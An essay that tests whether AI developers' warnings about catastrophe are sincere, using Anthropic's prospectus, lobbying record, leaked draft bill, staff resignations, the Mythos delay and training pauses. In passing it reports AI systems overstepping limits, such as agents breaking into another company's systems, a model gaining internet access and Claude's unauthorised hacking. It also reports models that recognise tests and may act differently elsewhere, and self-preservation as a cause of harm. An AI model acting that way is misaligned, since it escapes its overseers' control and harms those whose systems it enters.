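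This bears on the accusation that warnings of extinction are hype. If Anthropic had believed that such warnings sell shares, the prospectus would have been an ideal place for them, since the legal duty to disclose risks would have justified including them.

### The prospectus beside the essays

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic softened its language. He writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

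The table compares what Anthropic's leaders have said in public with what the company told investors.

| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%; Hubinger says staff "earnestly believe" it could happen | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
| Loss of control | Amodei said in September that within six to twelve months AI might lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | Advanced systems could do harm at scale without human intervention |
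| Speed | Amodei wants the industry to slow down | Success depends largely on having the best models |
| Safeguards | Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely | Current safeguards are incomplete, and some have failed |

Mowshowitz is right on extinction. Hubinger wrote about what he and his colleagues believe, whereas the prospectus uses the phrase "Concerns have been raised". That wording is true whether or not Anthropic shares the concerns, which makes it safer in court than a statement of the company's own opinion. The passage also makes the danger conditional on a lack of proper safeguards, so a hopeful investor could conclude that a careful company like Anthropic will avoid it. None of the press reports quotes a probability from the filing, although Amodei gives one freely in interviews.

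His reading of what Anthropic says about loss of control is too harsh. Anthropic states in its own voice that "there is a risk" of AI systems acting harmfully without human intervention, and names self-preservation as a possible cause. Its admissions about failed safeguards and hidden objectives are, if anything, blunter than Amodei's statement that safe AI is possible. Someone who read only the prospectus would learn a good deal about how imperfect Anthropic's control is, but much less about how bad its leaders think the consequences could be.

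Some of the flatness comes from the purpose of risk factors, which is to tell shareholders how they could lose money. Lawyers therefore have to describe every harm as a harm to the business. Carpenter mocks a passage in which Anthropic warns that flaws could pass from one Claude model to the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect, then concludes that this might impair its ability to deploy useful models. The State of AI expected harms to be described this way. Securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome, and a shareholder can lose no more than the whole investment, whether through bankruptcy or the end of the world.

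In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic presents AI's harms only as possible costs to itself. He compared the filing with his register of 103 AI risks, which includes people wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. This gives some support to the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. But Anthropic also lists job losses, cyberattacks and misinformation, and Chakravorti's register covers harms from many companies' systems, most of which Anthropic had no part in.

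He also found a more unusual item, in which Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by Claude could quote Amodei's essays to prove that the company knew of the danger. Warnings could therefore plausibly hurt the company that makes them, which critics who call them free advertising tend to leave out. But Anthropic lists this risk among hundreds of other conceivable problems, so its inclusion doesn't show that the company expects to lose much.

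The business plan is harder to reconcile with the essays than the tone is. According to Mowshowitz, the plan depends on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei has said that regulators should slow down the same process. These positions are logically compatible, because a company can want limits on the whole industry and still keep pace with its competitors until those limits exist. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That matches Amodei's September essay, which asked for coordination. But it means that investors were buying shares in a company whose success depends on the activity its chief executive considers most dangerous, although Anthropic did tell them so.

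Anthropic also uses the danger to sell its shares. In a letter to investors quoted by Ortutay, the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point. The letter is closer to Amodei's public message than the risk factors are. Within one document, Anthropic presents the danger as a reason to trust the company and, where the wording could matter in court, describes it in cautious legal language.

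The length of an earlier draft gives no sign that Anthropic cut the risk factors to please investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) describes a draft that Reuters saw in September, with about 80 pages of risks, while the October filing had 93. But page counts don't show changes in wording, so comparing the two texts line by line would be a better test.

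### Other companies' filings

SpaceX is the most useful comparison because it also sells an AI chatbot, Grok, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, gives a chance of AI catastrophe similar to Amodei's. SpaceX devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing to risk factors, according to Ortutay. That is about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Among other AI risks, SpaceX warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might produce explicit or abusive material, which could lead to lawsuits. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern times to go to such "existential extremes" in a filing.

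Musk and Amodei hold similar views and their companies filed under the same law, so the law alone can't explain Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic also had to consider Hubinger's statements and its own reputation for candour, while SpaceX's filing had to cover rockets and satellites. Even so, the comparison suggests that Anthropic chose to include more than the law required.

Readers can learn little from the length of a risk section alone. Quantinuum's is more than three times as long as the one Meta published when it went public in 2012 as Facebook, though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Prospectuses have generally grown longer since 2012.

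OpenAI has delayed its listing, so investors can't yet compare its risk factors with Altman's public statements. The comparison will be interesting because his public tone has changed more than Amodei's. But a company that lists second can copy the first one's wording, and if it does, investors will learn even less about what it believes from its warnings.

### What regulatory capture should look like

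Companies can ask lawmakers for specific rules. The regulatory capture charge predicts that Anthropic will support rules that burden newcomers more than established companies.

Fixed costs are the usual way to achieve this. Suppose safety reports and auditors cost every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. That is half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, but less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025. An incumbent seeking capture should therefore want expensive duties that apply to everyone, or a licence that only large companies can afford.

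An incumbent could also simply want to face as few rules as possible. People often confuse this with capture, but a company seeking capture asks for strict rules rather than weak ones or none.

### The record in the states

Most of the evidence comes from three state bills. They define the most capable models partly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

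| Bill | Main target | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Models above the computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers above the computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed in September 2025 |
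| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | In the version the legislature passed, developers that spent more than $100 million on training; in the signed version, roughly the same companies as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 |

All three leave out ordinary start-ups, which a capture strategy should hurt most. The thresholds don't remove the problem entirely. Under SB 53, a developer that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on the hypothetical $5 million compliance bill, about fourteen times the share that Anthropic would have spent in 2025. That difference could put a company trying to catch up with Anthropic at a disadvantage, though 1% of revenue would hardly keep it out of the market.

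The fight over SB 1047 went against the prediction in another way. OpenAI, Google and Meta, the incumbents the bill was supposed to benefit, all opposed it. Musk supported it, although his AI company, xAI, was a newcomer trying to catch up with them.

Anthropic's role is more ambiguous. It first asked for amendments and later told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accuses the company of lobbying to weaken regulation while appearing in public to support it. According to the post, Anthropic opposed enforcement before harm occurs, mandatory safety plans, an independent agency, whistleblower protections and identity checks on cloud customers. The post connects its opposition to identity checks to the interests of Amazon, an Anthropic investor that rents out computing power.

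Amodei gave his own account on X on 7 December 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he said every large AI company hated the bill. He had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral or supportive. He therefore wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

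Both accounts could be accurate. An ally trying to save a bill and an opponent trying to weaken it may ask for the same amendments. They differ in how they respond to the amended bill, and Anthropic gave it cautious support when its largest competitors did not. But weaker enforcement would have suited Anthropic whether the bill passed or failed.

The amendments don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well on either account. Removing enforcement powers would have helped OpenAI, Google and every other developer covered by the bill as much as Anthropic. It fits better with the simpler motive of wanting lighter rules.

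The RAISE Act gives clearer grounds for criticizing the company. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the bill's fines could be a risk to smaller companies. The forum post calls this clearly false, and the bill's threshold supports the criticism, because a company that has spent more than $100 million on training a model is not small by most standards. Opponents of AI regulation normally make the same argument as Clark, and an incumbent trying to use regulation against small rivals would have had little reason to make it. Anthropic later welcomed the version the governor signed.

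Amodei says that since SB 53 became law, Anthropic has promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and has helped pass the country's strongest law, in Illinois. If legislative records confirm this, Anthropic's lobbying is hard to explain as a wish for lighter rules. It could still be capture of the kind Karpf describes, since strict testing requirements cost less for a company that already does the tests. Checking that would require comparing each bill's requirements with what Anthropic and its rivals were already doing.

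### Campaign money

Companies and investors have also paid for campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei now says Anthropic paid for this kind of work specifically to counter Leading the Future.

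AI investors have put a lot of money into a committee that fights AI regulation. This is evidence against the accusation that the industry has a shared strategy of frightening people about AI to obtain favourable rules. Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" for the companies, and many people who stand to make money from AI evidently agree that regulation is bad for them.

Anthropic's donation isn't evidence of motive in the same way, because a company that fears AI and one that expects to profit from the rules would both pay for candidates who want safeguards. The sum was also affordable, since each of the seven founders sold shares worth about fourteen times as much at Anthropic's listing.

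In September 2026 Altman backed a slowdown, but OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped start Leading the Future, a committee opposed to many of the rules that might bring one about. Brockman gave as an individual, and he may sincerely prefer federal rules to a collection of state laws. Still, the donations of OpenAI's leaders, as well as their published statements, are evidence of what they think about regulation.

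### The fight over federal law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Whether doing so helps the developers depends on the federal standard that comes with it. A strong standard would replace many different rules with one at least as protective, while a weak one would remove the states' stricter rules and put little in their place.

Amodei opposed an early proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without a federal standard to replace their laws. He criticised it in the New York Times in June 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it the next month. His opposition is evidence against the view that Anthropic simply wants fewer rules.

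Later proposals combined pre-emption with new duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that this did too little. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September. They wanted to override state laws, but also to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models.

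Like SB 53, these proposals focused on the largest developers. A draft circulating in June did not cover most businesses that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says three people who knew of the effort had described it to Politico. The draft is valuable evidence because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. A public essay can improve a company's reputation even if nobody acts on it, but a confidential draft is useful mainly if lawmakers adopt it.

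*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

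Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws that Anthropic had supported in California and elsewhere.

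Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In his view, it reads as though the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Stanciuc that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

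*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft translated the company's published policy framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on pre-emption. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that he was willing to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and someone could abuse it.

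The fear of abuse is reasonable, particularly for a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon. But Mowshowitz points out that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He says the government has already done this to one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in an improvised and damaging way, so Anthropic had a direct commercial interest in making such orders harder to obtain. He also notes that the government might rely on information from an evaluator chosen by the developer.

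The draft's weakness is hard to explain as a negotiating tactic. Someone who wanted strong rules and expected Congress to water them down would normally start by asking for more than they hoped to get. A stronger bill already had sponsors from both parties, which makes it less likely that Anthropic believed only a modest one had any chance.

Amodei replied to criticism from Bullock in his December post. He said that congressional offices had asked for the text, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought the team went beyond its intended task. According to 华尔街见闻, he said that the team should not have presented the text as though it were a complete bill, and that the pre-emption clause was too broad. He accepted final responsibility for both mistakes. He also said he had never read the draft, because it was not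 a serious attempt to pass a law. He said that for a real bill he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

If that is true, the draft is poor evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but it may be better evidence of what Anthropic wants. Its lobbyists know the company's priorities, and when they turned its principles into a bill without close supervision, they wrote one that was easier on developers than a bill already before Congress. The people who write Anthropic's bills, sell its products and draft its filings also speak for the company, and Amodei doesn't check all of their work, though outsiders often treat the company's claims as his alone.

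The post drew a large and mostly hostile response. One critic, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company should be drafting American laws, and accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI. Others said he wanted to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's. Of the terms reported, the power to block a release comes closest to supporting their claim, because a developer cannot recall an open model once it is out, but the draft made that power very hard to use.

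### Capture, lighter rules or sincere concern

The leaked draft damaged Anthropic's credibility, and it better fits the charge of safetywashing. It doesn't support the charge of regulatory capture, because its terms would have helped every frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google, and self-certified evaluators would have kept costs low for newcomers. The table applies the same test to the rest of the record.

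| Finding | Seeking capture | Seeking lighter rules | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, then cautiously backed it | No | Partly | Yes, if it was trying to prevent a veto |
| Anthropic supported SB 53 and its exemption for smaller companies | Only against large rivals | No | Yes |
| Clark said the RAISE Act could hurt small companies | No | Yes | No |
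| Amodei opposed the moratorium on state laws | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic promoted stricter laws in other states | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic circulated the weak federal draft | No | Yes | No |

Only the donation fully fits the charge of regulatory capture, and it fits sincere concern equally well. The strongest evidence against Anthropic's sincerity, Clark's remark and the federal draft, shows the company asking for too little regulation. Critics who accuse it of exaggerating the danger to obtain strict rules have to explain why it asked for weak ones when it thought its requests would stay private.

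A company might also say different things in meetings that leave no documents. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Clark talks about alignment in public but tells officials much the same thing about existential risk as OpenAI's lobbyists do. Samin offers no records of these conversations and invites readers to ask the officials. If he is right, Anthropic gives officials a milder account of the danger than it gives the public, even though officials have more power to act on it. Notes from such meetings would be a better test of this than another essay.

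Amodei has said what Anthropic will support, which will make it easier to compare the company's statements with its position on the next bill. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of his whole post, in which he calls for internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, and evaluators with access like that of employees. He also wants waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and rules that can hold back a model when its safeguards fall short. He says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the leaked draft set a limit that states could not exceed on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei expects the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and intends to take part himself, so he should know what the next bill contains.

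## Warnings and decisions that cost the speaker money

Lobbying records show what a company wants lawmakers to impose on everyone, but not what the company or its staff would give up voluntarily. Several people have made sacrifices to leave OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have delayed profitable work. A sacrifice is good evidence of a belief only if someone without the belief would have refused to make it. Judging that requires knowing what the person or company expected to lose at the time and what they might have gained in return.

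### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle highly capable AI responsibly. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and reported in Vox that it barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

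Kokotajlo refused to sign. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million, and Kokotajlo has said the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal everything he knew.

He appears to have kept the equity in the end. After Vox published its report in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Altman's signature appears on documents that gave the company wide powers over employees' equity, which casts some doubt on his claim that he did not know, although executives sometimes sign documents without reading them.

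The outcome only slightly weakens Kokotajlo's refusal as evidence, because he had good reason to expect to lose most of his wealth when he refused. Someone who only wanted attention could have found a cheaper way to get it. He did gain a reputation for integrity and later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, but he could hardly have counted on either at the time.

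Some of his admirers suggested that donors repay part of the money he stood to lose, to encourage others to come forward. This would probably work, but if people who left later expected donors to compensate them, their sacrifices would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

### How shares and contracts keep people quiet

A non-disparagement agreement also makes silence less informative to outsiders. In the earlier example, a listener gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that people cannot control a certain system. Suppose ten people leave the company that built it and none of them complains. If each independently had a 50% chance of speaking up about a serious problem, and no chance of complaining if there were none, their silence would reduce the listener's probability to about 0.0002. If the agreement lowered the chance of speaking up about a serious problem to 5%, their silence would reduce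 it only to 0.13.

Former OpenAI employees could not mention the agreement, so outsiders didn't know which of these calculations to use. Anyone who took comfort from the quiet departures before May 2024 probably took more than was justified.

Shares can have a similar effect without any special contract. A former employee who still owns shares loses money if their criticism lowers the company's value. If the company is private, they may also need its cooperation to sell, and may fear being left out of the next sale if they criticize it. Anthropic's listing should weaken this fear, since employees who can sell on the stock market don't need the company's help.

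Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also reports that he described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk. If he was right, the company's financial interest affected its published research as well as what people said after they left.

OpenAI no longer threatens employees' vested equity, but they can still lose their jobs. In early October 2026, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives the company's explanation that the three had mishandled sensitive information. It also quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, who accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said it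 was crucial to know what kind of information the three had mishandled. Unless the company discloses this, the remaining staff may not know whether they could safely tell an outsider about a failed safeguard.

### Coxon leaves two months early

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused AI companies of racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

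Coxon left Anthropic with no shares because employees receive their first ones only after six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has equity in OpenAI, where he did most of the three years of research that Huamani (2026) attributes to him. He accused both companies, so his stake in OpenAI gave him a financial reason to say less.

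Nobody has published the value of what Coxon gave up, though Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars. The timing is better evidence of his motives than the amount. Anthropic had filed for its listing, and Coxon's first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before trading began. Someone who cared mainly about money could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same warning. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, but he could have sought that attention in November too.

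His sacrifice is therefore strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence for his forecast, because a sincere person can be wrong about how quickly AI will improve. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure.

Coxon reported one observation from his daily work that bears directly on control: the models detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. If so, a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The developers' assurances rest largely on such tests. According to So8res, Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost at once.

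### Robinson leaves with more experience

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, criticising a process he had helped to run. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

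Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, reports his conclusion that a place where such things happen should not be growing artificial minds that may be smarter than people and may not do what people want.

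He wants developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

Robinson has not said publicly what he gave up, and after more than three years he had probably earned much of his equity. Some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. 爱范儿 quotes one who joked that people find their moral compass once they have enough money that their grandchildren won't need to work.

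Disclosure would help in more ways than these critics suggest. If Robinson still holds OpenAI shares, his essay could cost him money. If he has sold them all, the essay cost him less, but he also has less reason to slant what he says, so it can still be worth hearing.

Josh Marshall, a journalist who distrusts both enthusiasm about AI and predictions of doom, found Robinson unusually credible for another reason. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Marshall says that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and came to think he could not rule it out. This makes Robinson a partial exception to the problem that people already worried about AI choose to work at AI companies. Marshall also wondered whether three years at OpenAI had led Robinson to absorb some of its assumptions.

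In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. Those who leave can speak more freely, as Hinton did after he left Google, but they soon no longer know what is happening inside. If most worried employees took Bengio's advice, the public would hear from more critics in the short term, but later fewer people inside the companies would be inclined to report a failed safeguard.

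### Holding back Mythos

Companies' sacrifices are harder to judge than individuals', because companies usually have several reasons for what they do. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

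Altman reportedly dismissed the warnings about Mythos as fear-based marketing. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a commercial reason to belittle the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often disputes AI companies' claims, was also critical.

The technology writer Om Malik develops the argument more fully in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). He calls the restricted release "controlled revelation", in which a company chooses which true facts to disclose, and in what order, to give listeners an impression that suits it. Anthropic could say that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, and almost nobody could check. Malik also thinks that the company seems like the one honest developer because it admits danger, so people demand less evidence from it.

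He is right that a secret model is good for a company's mystique. However, the general release in June let customers judge Mythos for themselves, which would have embarrassed a company that had invented the model's abilities. That check was incomplete because the new safeguards blocked some of the requests that would show how well the model could hack. Anthropic provided a little more evidence in October, when it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the ability was real, and the delay covered about half of the eight months before a competitor came close.

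Withholding Mythos probably cost Anthropic less than a four-month lead suggests. A developer can use a model for its own research without selling it, and the partners' interest helped advertise Mythos. Even a company indifferent to public safety might have waited, because it could have faced lawsuits and government action if criminals had used the model to break into a hospital or bank.

The delay is still reasonable evidence that Anthropic thought Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, but poor evidence that the company feared losing control of the model, since the safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing it. An expensive precaution is evidence only for a belief that would explain it, though the company's supporters sometimes treat any such precaution as proof that its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

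### Pausing the work itself

OpenAI's pauses had more to do with control. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), that the company would pause for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's November account, explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

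An eleven-day pause is about 3% of a year's training time, and the chips could do other work in the meantime. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to stop. A food company that finds glass in a jar will halt production whatever its managers believe about food safety, because the next jar could ruin the company. Any developer whose agents had broken into another company's systems would have had a similar reason to repair its containment.

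The pauses are therefore better evidence about the state of OpenAI's safeguards than about its executives' sincerity. By stopping, the company admitted that its controls had not been good enough. This admission could hurt the company with customers, and critics of its safety record should give the admission more weight than the promises that came with it.

Altman has made several promises to put safety or OpenAI's mission ahead of business interests. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Asked three weeks later what would happen if putting the mission first hurt the share price, he replied "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). This remark would be more credible after a real fall in the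 share price, but OpenAI had postponed its listing and had no public share price, and Altman himself has no equity in the company.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

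This corporate decision fits the warnings about control most closely. Anthropic was not responding to an accident, and it did not wait for its competitors to agree. In September, Karpf had pointed out that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown while Anthropic was ahead, when such a slowdown would have protected its lead. A delay that binds only Anthropic puts that lead at risk. The decision also went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which the company would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

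It is less clear how much the training delay cost Anthropic. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can presumably make up some of the lost time.

That estimate is about the benefit to the world, and a company can lose a lot from a delay that achieves little. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critic argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. If its lead is already that small, losing the full six weeks would put it behind. But if the delay also sets back Anthropic's own progress by only a few days, the company loses little.

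Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic was ready to start training in November. Internal schedules from October would show whether the company postponed a planned run or announced a wait that it faced anyway. The announcement came 11 days after the listing, too late to reduce what investors paid for the new shares. A developer that wanted to prove its sincerity could have announced the delay before the sale.

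### Two lists of nine

In October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked which of Anthropic's actions showed what kind of company it really was. A leaked federal bill had prompted his criticism, but his list of nine items covered much more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the full list. Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

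Calvin's first four items are about how fast Anthropic is developing AI. The company has formed a team to design its own chips, agreed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and it says that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slowdown. This fairly answers a charge of breaking a promise, but it doesn't explain why the company would continue with all of them after that call.

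The computing deals are also a costly signal, far more expensive than any delay. A company would not commit $500 billion if it expected regulators or its own ethical concerns to halt its work for long. The deals show that Anthropic expects to keep growing quickly, but not that it will train dangerous models, since it could use much of the computing power to serve existing customers.

Calvin objected, as the MisAnthropic signatories later did, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. He also said that it had written a weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. A promise that a company can drop when it becomes expensive is weak evidence, so outsiders have less reason to trust the 14-day waiting rule, which Anthropic also imposed on itself.

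Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", made after a White House agreement on AI, and a letter to Congress about Claude's unauthorised hacking. The letter blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from it, which makes it one of the clearest examples of a developer giving lawmakers more reassurance than it could support.

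The table sets out Amodei's own list, with a reason why a company that wasn't worried might have made each decision anyway.

| Anthropic's decision | Main cost | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Goodwill in Washington | Rules close to its existing practice would burden rivals more |
| Strict filters on biology | Lost sales and annoyed scientists | An attack using Claude could ruin the company |
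| Delaying Mythos | Part of a several-month lead | Publicity, and less risk of lawsuits |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Some political friction | Influence over future rules |
| Clashing with the Department of War | Government business | Approval from staff and customers |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Friction with chip makers | The controls slow its Chinese competitors |
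| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Sales | Protection against copying, and favour in Washington |
| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and embarrassing findings | Some laws require disclosure, and cautious customers like it |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the shares | Public goodwill around the listing |

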